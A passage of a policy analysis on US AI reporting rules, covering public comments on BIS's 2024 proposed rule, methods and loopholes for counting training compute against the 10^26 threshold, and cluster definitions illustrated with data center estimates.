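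Several groups worried that even quarterly reports would miss sudden progress. IAPS, a policy institute, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS request extra reports when a breakthrough came between filing dates. Palisade Research proposed that companies report major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense within five days, and Chaudhry proposed one week for dangerous capabilities that a company had not expected. Unlike MIRI's one-week notice for unplanned runs, these proposals would cover a model that turned out to be much more capable than its developer had predicted. But a company would have to judge for itself what counted as major or unexpected, whereas a compute threshold leaves less room for argument.

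### Keeping the reports secret

BIS proposed to collect the reports by email, though they may contain some of the most valuable commercial information in the world. SIIA pointed out that if companies encrypted their attachments and sent the passwords in separate emails, anyone who broke into the inbox could open the attachments. It preferred a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, with the data held in an isolated system. CCIA also wanted something safer than email. Both groups and the Chamber asked for assurance that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

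BIS had already promised to treat the information as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but that would not stop hackers. The criticism of email was clearly right, and even the Center for AI Policy, which supported mandatory reports, recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. MIRI proposed several levels of secrecy, with the strictest for new training methods and possibly for details such as the location of model weights. Test results would have less protection, so that BIS could share them with the government's AI testing specialists.

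Bullock reports that OpenAI also asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure the continued availability of safe and reliable AI. These limits would have given companies more certainty, but they might have ruled out many of the questions that MIRI wanted BIS to ask.

### Compute and open models

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but argued that reporting should depend on a model's performance rather than its compute. It argued that some models trained with little compute could be more dangerous than others trained with a great deal. A performance test could not give BIS six months' notice of a training run, though it could work as an additional trigger for finished models.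 MIRI accepted most of the criticisms of compute but still considered it the best measure available, provided that BIS updated the threshold regularly.

The center also argued that questions about who owns and holds a model's weights make little sense for open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally and in several countries. This is a reasonable objection to those questions but a weaker one to the rule as a whole, because someone must pay for the tens of thousands of chips used in a run of 10^26 operations, and that person or organization could file.

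### Calls for wider reports

Other commenters wanted BIS to collect more information, and from more people. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests because companies usually report averages, which can hide the worst results. In his hypothetical example, 100 biologists test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model improves their performance by 10% on average, but by 20% for ten of them. Chaudhry also wanted anonymized profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the company.

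Palisade Research recommended that BIS interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster so that it heard from several teams. It also wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with certain dangerous abilities, and to submit a short summary that non-experts could understand. Palisade, IAPS and Chaudhry all asked for a way for staff to contact BIS directly. This last proposal was perhaps the most useful, because under the draft BIS would have learned everything from the company itself. An employee could tell BIS about a run that the company had not reported, which no improvement to the questionnaire would reveal.

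According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle, so a lawsuit seemed unlikely. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

### How the rule ended

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it, and Winston & Strawn expected a final rule in 2025. BIS had not issued one when the 2023 order ended in January 2025.

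The proposal nevertheless stayed on the Commerce Department's agenda, its list of rules in preparation. In September 2025 Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the spring agenda still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage". The rule was not a new entry, so BIS had probably carried it over from an earlier agenda without intending to finish it. The agenda also had an entry for rescinding the Biden administration's rule on exports of AI chips, but no similar entry for the reporting rule.

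By 2026 the proposed rule seems to have dropped out of the Department of Commerce's plans. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 describes three main BIS actions, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of a newer agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. However, the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the agenda itself may still list the reporting rule.

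None of these documents records a formal withdrawal, and it is unclear whether BIS ever made one. Either way, the rule is not binding because it was only proposed. To revive it, BIS would at least have to rewrite its legal basis, which cites the revoked order alongside the Defense Production Act.

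## How a training run is counted against the 10^26 threshold

California's law and the FRONTIER Act bill use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2024 proposed rule. Developers have to estimate the operations in a large training run because nobody counts them one by one. The total depends on the estimation method and on which stages of training the law requires developers to add together. These choices matter most near the threshold, where a developer that would rather not report has the most to gain from a low count.

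### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model and its data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations each. The multiplier varies with the model's design. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a usual range of 5 to 8 and uses 6 as its baseline.

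With a multiplier of 6, training a model with 10^12 (a trillion) parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 (17 trillion) tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With a multiplier of 5 the total would be 8.5 × 10^25, and with 8 it would be 1.36 × 10^26. The developer can work out the multiplier from the model's design, but an outsider who knew only the number of parameters and tokens could not be sure whether the run exceeded the threshold.

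Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Only those active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Mistakenly using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times the correct figure.

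The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of H100 time to train its model Grok 4. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed it would perform about 8.9 × 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used about 5 × 10^26, which implies a utilization of roughly 56%. The estimate of H100 hours is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

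The two methods can disagree even when all the inputs are right. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which adds operations that the formula with the 6 leaves out. Repeating the whole prediction step would add two operations to the six, so a run of 9 × 10^25 by the formula would be 1.2 × 10^26 on the hardware. The copy of Epoch AI's database on DataHub records the two separately, with one field for the utilization of the hardware and another for the utilization that the model's own arithmetic accounts for. Neither California's definition nor the bill's specifies which count to use. Both refer to a model trained "using" a quantity of computing power, which seems to favor including the repeated work, since the chips did it.

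### What counts as one operation

Training consists mostly of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A chip can do this with a single instruction, so a developer could plausibly count it as one operation or two. A note to BIS's draft rule in the Federal Register counts each step as two, "consistent with industry conventions". The factor of 6 assumes the same convention. Counting each step once would halve a developer's total, and the trillion-parameter model above would drop to 5.1 × 10^25.

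The definitions of a frontier model in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refer only to "integer or floating-point operations" and omit BIS's note. A court would probably follow the industry convention, but a sentence in each text on how to count operations would have settled the question.

All three texts also omit numerical precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Suppose officials learned that a company had spent 50 million H100-hours on a model at 50% utilization. They could not tell whether the run crossed the 10^26 threshold without knowing the number format, because it would have taken about 9 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers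 and 1.8 × 10^26 with 8-bit ones.

On the plain wording, an operation counts the same at any precision, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to shorter numbers. But as developers make that switch, a run can reach the threshold with less and less hardware. In its export rules for AI chips, BIS instead multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it is processing. Doing the same for training runs would tie the count more closely to the hardware, but it would also let developers lower their count by using shorter numbers.

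### One run, or every stage together

Under BIS's draft, a company would have to notify the bureau of "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The definition of training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a post-training run above the threshold would count by itself. But the Federal Register text has no rule for adding one run's operations to another's. Because BIS defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns, it could have argued that pre-training and the post-training that follows are a single process, and a company could have argued that they are two.

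California's law removes most of this doubt. It counts compute from the original run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The bill uses nearly the same wording but ends with "substantial modification". A law-firm guide, JD Supra's *California SB 53*, advises companies to start by listing every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimating the cumulative compute.

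Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for post-training. Under a literal reading of the federal draft, these are two runs below the threshold, and the developer does not have to give notice. Under California's law and the bill, the developer has a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The total passes 10^26 two-thirds of the way through post-training, but the California duties can start earlier because the law also covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold.

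If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations using another 10^24, the update would not count as a reportable run under the draft. Under the cumulative rule, the updated model's total is 1.21 × 10^26, so every later version is also a frontier model, however slight the change. A small update can also push a model over the threshold.

| Training history | 2024 proposed rule, read literally | California law and FRONTIER Act bill |
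|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 | Two runs, both below | 1.1 × 10^26, above |
| 1.2 × 10^26, then 10^24 | First run above, update below | 1.21 × 10^26, still above |
| 9.9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^24 | Two runs, both below | 1.01 × 10^26, above |

When BIS wrote its draft, the two approaches would seldom have given different results. In the largest case that Heim and Koessler knew of, fine-tuning took about 14% of pre-training compute. At that ratio, only models pre-trained with about 8.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations would be frontier models in California but fall outside the federal draft. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the lower end of that range drops to 5 × 10^25. The cumulative rule is clearly better for an industry that is shifting compute toward reinforcement learning.

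California's counting rule still has gaps. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. Neither company meets that definition, so nobody would owe a report on the model. The California Legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally, which might stop two subsidiaries of one parent from avoiding the duty by splitting a run, but the instruction would probably not extend the duty to two unrelated companies.

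The bill's definition of a substantial modification makes little sense in a rule for counting compute. It covers significant changes in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that call for a new risk assessment, but releasing weights takes no training. The definition also applies only to models that are already frontier models, whereas the counting rule has to work for models that have not yet reached the threshold. The bill would give the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and those criteria could fix both problems. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would count in any case, because the counting rule names them separately.

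### Synthetic data, distillation and discarded experiments

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models have written. Generating this data is inference, so it is unclear whether the compute counts toward the run that uses it. California's phrase "computing for the original training run" could include it, since the company produces the data for that run, or could equally refer only to the steps that adjust the model's parameters. Epoch AI's database, as copied on DataHub, has a separate field for the compute used to generate synthetic or distillation data, so at least some researchers regard it as a separate quantity that they can estimate.

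The same doubt applies to reinforcement learning, where the model first produces many attempts at a task and then learns from some of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from one takes about six. A model that learns from half of the tokens it produces would therefore spend about 40% of the compute on producing them. In the example above, that is 1.2 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 operations of post-training. Leaving it out would lower the total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. That would be hard to defend, because the attempts are part of reinforcement learning and California's law counts the computing for reinforcement learning. The argument for counting the compute used to make synthetic data is weaker when a company buys the data or generates it months earlier.

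Distillation uses an existing model (the teacher) to train a new one (the student). Under the California wording, the teacher's compute probably does not count toward the student's total, because the student is a new model rather than a modification of the teacher. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then not be a frontier model, even if its teacher took 5 × 10^26. A developer that trained both would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but a company that only bought access to someone else's teacher would not be.

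*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos for ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold, besides using more computation when the model runs. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a model. California's counting rule clearly covers fine-tuning. Expansion looks like a material modification of the earlier model, while reusing a few components is harder to classify.

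The texts count compute by model or by run, so experiments that each produce a different model are not added together. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, regards experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A company could carry out a hundred experiments of 5 × 10^25 operations each, 5 × 10^27 in total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

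When a training run goes wrong, the developer usually goes back to a copy of the model saved before the problem and continues from there. The training up to that copy should count, because it contributed to the final model. It is less clear whether to count the discarded steps after that copy, since they left nothing in the final model but the developer did use the compute while training it. A run abandoned at 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have been reportable under BIS's draft, which covered runs whether or not they produced a usable model.

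### How many models are above the threshold

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put it at 4.6 × 10^26 and rated the estimate as high-precision. The list also includes a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI also rates as speculative in data that run to the summer of 2026.

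These three models, from two developers, are the ones with published estimates above the threshold. Sources differ on OpenAI's models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts placed only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. But Epoch AI's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and its later data put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, both below the threshold.

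The estimates are too rough to settle whether a training run crossed the threshold. Where developers publish little, Epoch AI infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by that factor, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

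Epoch AI gives no compute figure at all for newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Google's Gemini 3 models. The public therefore does not know how many models are above the threshold in December 2026, but the number is almost certainly larger than three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models is growing fivefold each year.

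Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, from 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the median projection is 235. These figures exclude models that developers never disclose and count a base model and its post-trained versions as one. Under California's rule each version could be a separate frontier model, so the legal count would be higher.

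Outsiders could work out that Grok 3 was above the threshold because xAI had talked about its hardware. When a company discloses nothing, a reporting duty may be the only way to find out whether a training run crossed the threshold, and officials may have no independent figure to check the report against.

### Whether 10^26 still picks out the right models

Critics of compute thresholds can now cite the Epoch AI data, which include scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into a single number.

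| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 143.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at least as well as Grok 4 nine months later, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The margins of error on the scores overlap, and benchmarks do not measure danger directly. Still, if Grok 4 was capable enough to deserve a report in 2025, a model of similar ability seems to deserve one in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment adds that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below the threshold even though the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them far easier to hijack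 and jailbreak than similar American models.

A defender of the threshold can answer that it is meant to identify the leading developers. V4 Pro came out a day after GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, V4 Pro's lower score put DeepSeek about ten months behind. A threshold that identifies the first developers to reach a new level of ability gives officials some warning of what others will be able to do a year later.

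GPT-5 is a problem for this defense. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the model stayed below 10^26 operations and still scored higher than Grok 4, which used more than seven times as much compute. The threshold would then have missed one of the leading models. Transformer also notes that evaluators did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

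Heavier post-training also weakens compute as a proxy for ability. Heim and Koessler's case for compute relies on scaling laws, which concern pre-training. An operation of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than an operation of pre-training, but the cumulative rule counts them equally. The rule covers more models than one that applies to single runs, but its total is harder to interpret.

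The fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the growth in frontier training compute at 350 million times over 13 years. Epoch AI warned that a 10^26 threshold could become hard to operate within a few years unless regulators raised it. The threshold may soon cover hundreds of models that are unremarkable for their time, while missing efficient models that are notable. Raising it would exclude the unremarkable models but miss more of the efficient ones.

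### Updates, spending tests and capability tests

A common proposal is that regulators should revise the threshold regularly, and most of the legal texts provide for this in some form. The 2023 order directed Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. BIS promised in the Federal Register to do so "as appropriate", but it set no schedule and wrote the threshold into the rule itself.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department may recommend a higher threshold, a lower one or a different kind of test, but only the legislature can adopt a change.

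A spending test counts a developer's whole training budget, including the experiments and failed runs that a count by model leaves out, and auditors already know how to check spending. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an advocacy group for AI regulation, would cover developers that have begun a run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER Act bill also has spending tests for its heavier duties.

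ARI's spending test also adjusts as hardware gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, or about $98 million for each 10^26 operations, so in 2025 a single run at the threshold would nearly have met the spending test. According to Epoch AI, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. If training costs fall at the same rate, a run at the threshold would cost about $44 million by mid-2027, and ARI would exempt a small firm that trained one such model and little else. Because developers must meet both of ARI's tests to be covered, the spending test can only remove developers from coverage. To cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a law would have to make either test sufficient by itself.

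Testing what models can do would avoid the weakness of using compute as a proxy. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually, with CAISI's help, adopt a workable definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would treat DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4 alike, but someone would have to test many models to find the ones that qualify. Regulators would still need the compute threshold to get notice before a run.

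Regulators could also set a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists one by Scher that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. These are bans, and their limits are much lower than the threshold in any American reporting rule, but applying the same ratio to a 10^26 threshold would give a post-training threshold of 10^25. The developer in the earlier example would cross it with 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, however much compute it had used for pre-training. Officials would then learn about large improvements to existing models, which a rule aimed at big new runs can miss.

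Under Congress's bill, by contrast, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The House text lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, yet those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress to amend the law.

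## What a computing cluster report would show

The cluster duty in the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule applied even if nobody had trained a model on the machines, so it avoided the difficulties of counting a training run's operations. The test was the machines' theoretical maximum speed, which depends heavily on the chips and the number format assumed.

### Two definitions

The order's definition of a cluster appeared in the Federal Register on November 1, 2023, and BIS's version on September 11, 2024. Both set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, but BIS changed most of the other conditions.

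| Condition | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | None |
| Network between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | No mention | Does not count |
| Event that requires a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster |

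Gbit/s stands for gigabits per second, a measure of how fast data moves between machines. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, so fast chips with slow links are of little use for a large run. Both texts count machines that are "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

The higher network speed left out clusters with older equipment. In its performance comparisons, NVIDIA pairs the A100 with HDR networking, which carries 200 Gbit/s per link, and the newer H100 with NDR, which carries 400. BIS drew its line between the two. This affected almost no A100 owners, because a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. But a company could have bought new chips and connected them with 200 Gbit/s links. Neither text specifies whether the speed is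 that of a link, a chip or a whole machine. A server with eight chips, each on its own 200 Gbit/s link, can move 1,600 Gbit/s in total, and its owner could still have claimed to be below the line.

Removing the single-datacenter requirement matters more. Suppose a developer puts 30,000 H100s in each of two datacenters 20 kilometers apart. Each site can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the two together about 1.2 × 10^20. Under the order, these would have been two separate clusters, each too small to report. The draft rule would have counted them as one reportable cluster, as long as the link between the sites was faster than 300 Gbit/s.

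Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across several buildings and campuses a growing focus for the industry, and the top two sites it discusses, Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each include several campuses. The draft rule would have fit such clusters better than the order did, but it still referred to "data center networking", and a company could have argued that a long-distance line between cities didn't qualify. A developer whose sites exchanged results only occasionally might also have managed with slower links, and each site would then have counted separately.

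BIS also added the words "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that saves work when many of a model's numbers are zero, and according to NVIDIA it doubles the speed of standard operations. Under the order, an official could have treated the doubled speed as the theoretical maximum, which would have made about 25,000 H100s a reportable cluster. With sparsity excluded, the number is about 50,000.

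The last change looks like a drafting mistake. Possessing a cluster was enough to require a report under the order, but under the draft's section 702.7, a company that already had its cluster when the rule took effect and added nothing to it had no event to report. BIS evidently wanted those companies to file, because the preamble includes companies that "have developed" large clusters.

### How many chips make a cluster

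Morrison Foerster's estimate that the threshold equals about 50,000 H100s is correct for 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists the chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Those speeds include sparsity, so the draft rule would halve them. A cluster would then need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold at 16 bits, or 50,500 at 8 bits.

Newer chips bring the number down quickly. NVIDIA says a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips reaches 360 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and 720 quadrillion at 8 bits, again with sparsity. Its figures for the Rubin chip, now in full production, already exclude sparsity.

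| Chip | 16-bit speed (operations per second) | Chips for 10^20 | 8-bit speed (operations per second) | Chips for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |

Rubin can also train on 4-bit numbers, at 35 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, about 2,900 chips, or 40 racks, reach the threshold. Because neither text names a number format, the threshold could mean anywhere from 2,900 to 25,000 of the newest chips. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the lowest count, since the manufacturer lists the 4-bit speed under training. An owner could reply that hardly anyone trains with 4-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity (Epoch AI's *Methodology*), so 8 bits is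 the most sensible basis for the count.

On that basis, 10^20 operations per second is no longer a high threshold. NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin chips and has seven times the threshold speed at 8 bits, so a cluster at the threshold would draw only about 14 megawatts. BIS expected to hear only from well-resourced technology companies, but a mid-sized cloud company could own a reportable cluster of Rubin chips.

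### How long such a cluster needs for 10^26 operations

A cluster at the threshold running at its theoretical maximum speed performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Assuming the chips reach a third of that speed, the same number of operations takes about 35 days.

A cluster 10% below the threshold, with about 45,500 H100s at 8 bits, would need about 39 days under the same assumption. A cluster half the threshold size would need 69 days, and one a quarter of the size 139 days. A developer that kept its cluster 10% below the threshold would therefore take four days longer and avoid the cluster report. BIS would have learned of its model only through the separate duty to report the training run.

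These times assume that the developer trains in the same number format that officials used to measure the cluster. If 2,900 Rubin chips meet the reporting threshold because of their 4-bit speed but the developer trains at 16 bits, 10^26 operations take about 100 days at full speed and 300 days at a third of full speed. Some clusters above the threshold would therefore take much longer to train a reportable model than some clusters below it.

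### The largest clusters in 2026

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses the result in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's speed at 8 bits without sparsity. The 10^20 threshold is about 50,500 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI gave these figures for the five largest known sites in late November 2026 and lists each site's users.

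| Site | Owner | Users | H100 equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 29 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 16 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 |

If all the chips at Colossus 2 could work on one model at a third of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold, in about 29 hours. A tenth of the chips would need about 12 days. The owner of such a site does not have to plan a run of that size months ahead, which makes quarterly notices about future plans less effective.

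Epoch AI estimates that 31 American sites were above 50,500 H100 equivalents in mid-June 2026, and that 23 of those were above 100,000. Eight companies owned 30 of the sites, and Google owned 12 of them. Epoch AI does not list an owner for the remaining site. The 2023 order's reporting duty would have applied to a short and fairly obvious list of companies.

But a site may contain several clusters, or none that qualifies. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center whether or not a network joins them, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among users. The count also misses smaller sites, because Epoch AI generally includes American data centers only if they will draw about 100 megawatts when complete, seven times as much as a threshold cluster of Rubin chips. It estimates that its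 database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%.

Any single report would go out of date quickly, because owners fill these sites in stages. Stargate Abilene grew nearly eightfold, from about 130,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025 to 1,019,000 on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). In the draft rule's preamble, BIS asked companies that had answered its survey to report additions and changes, but the rule's text did not say whether expanding a cluster counted as "developing" one.

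### What the report contains

The 2023 order required reports of a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of all three for the largest sites, so reports on those sites would mainly have given officials more precise information. Officials would have learned more about the smaller clusters that nobody tracks.

The draft rule was vaguer about clusters than the order was. Of the four topics BIS's questions had to cover, three concern models and the fourth is open-ended. The Federal Register text mentions a cluster's location and computing power only where the preamble restates the order. BIS could still have asked about them, and surely would have, but a company that owned a cluster but developed no models might have received a questionnaire that barely applied to it.

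Neither text required the owner to report who used the cluster, which models they worked on, or whether the chips were training models or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research, including training. If a developer switched half of a site's computing power from serving customers to automated AI research, the cluster's existence, location and total computing power would not change, so the owner would have nothing new to report.

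### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A list of cluster owners could therefore have left out both developers, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer, and Anthropic about 1.19 million.

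Oracle, for example, would have reported a cluster in Abilene, Texas, capable of about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. OpenAI is publicly known to use that site, but such arrangements are often secret. In October 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta as both the chip owner and the user at a site in Cedar Rapids, but marked both entries "speculative".

A tenant might have had to report a cluster it leased. A developer with an exclusive lease on a whole site arguably possesses the cluster, while one that rents chips by the hour does not, and neither text defines possession. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* interpreted the draft rule as covering both developers and the cloud companies that supply them. Under that interpretation, BIS would have received one report on the machines and another on the training run. If the developer had not reported,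 BIS would still have had the cloud company's report, but it would not have named the developer.

BIS could have asked the cloud company for more, because its list of topics was open-ended. Industry groups had already objected to this approach in response to other proposals. In January 2024 SIIA (2024) told BIS that asking a cloud provider for details of a customer's model would "likely yield no responsive information" and would drive customers to foreign providers. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) made a similar point about the planned reports on foreign customers, and asked how they would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which bars such providers from disclosing customer records without legal process.

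The trade groups are probably right about the details of a model, but they are less convincing about the basic facts, because a cloud company has to know whom to bill, for how many chips and for how long. A customer that rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days uses 72 million chip-hours. At a third of the chips' 8-bit speed, that is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, enough for a reportable run. The bill would not prove that any training took place, since the customer may have spent those hours serving users, but it would give officials a reason to ask. The legal question about customer records would also have to be settled before officials could use the bill.

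The order came closest to this in its separate provision on foreign customers. Cloud companies would have had to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and to collect the same information from foreign firms that resold their services. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the provision applied only to runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's definition. It would not have covered a foreign customer's run spread over two data centers.

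When a cluster's owner is also the AI developer, the report would still not show how the company divides its machines. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide largely because outsiders do not know how Google allocates chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Adding up the reports on Google's clusters would give only the company-wide total.

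Both cluster definitions are now without force, and under California's law owning a cluster, however large, does not make a company a frontier developer.

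## State laws and the FRONTIER Act bill: who is covered and what they publish

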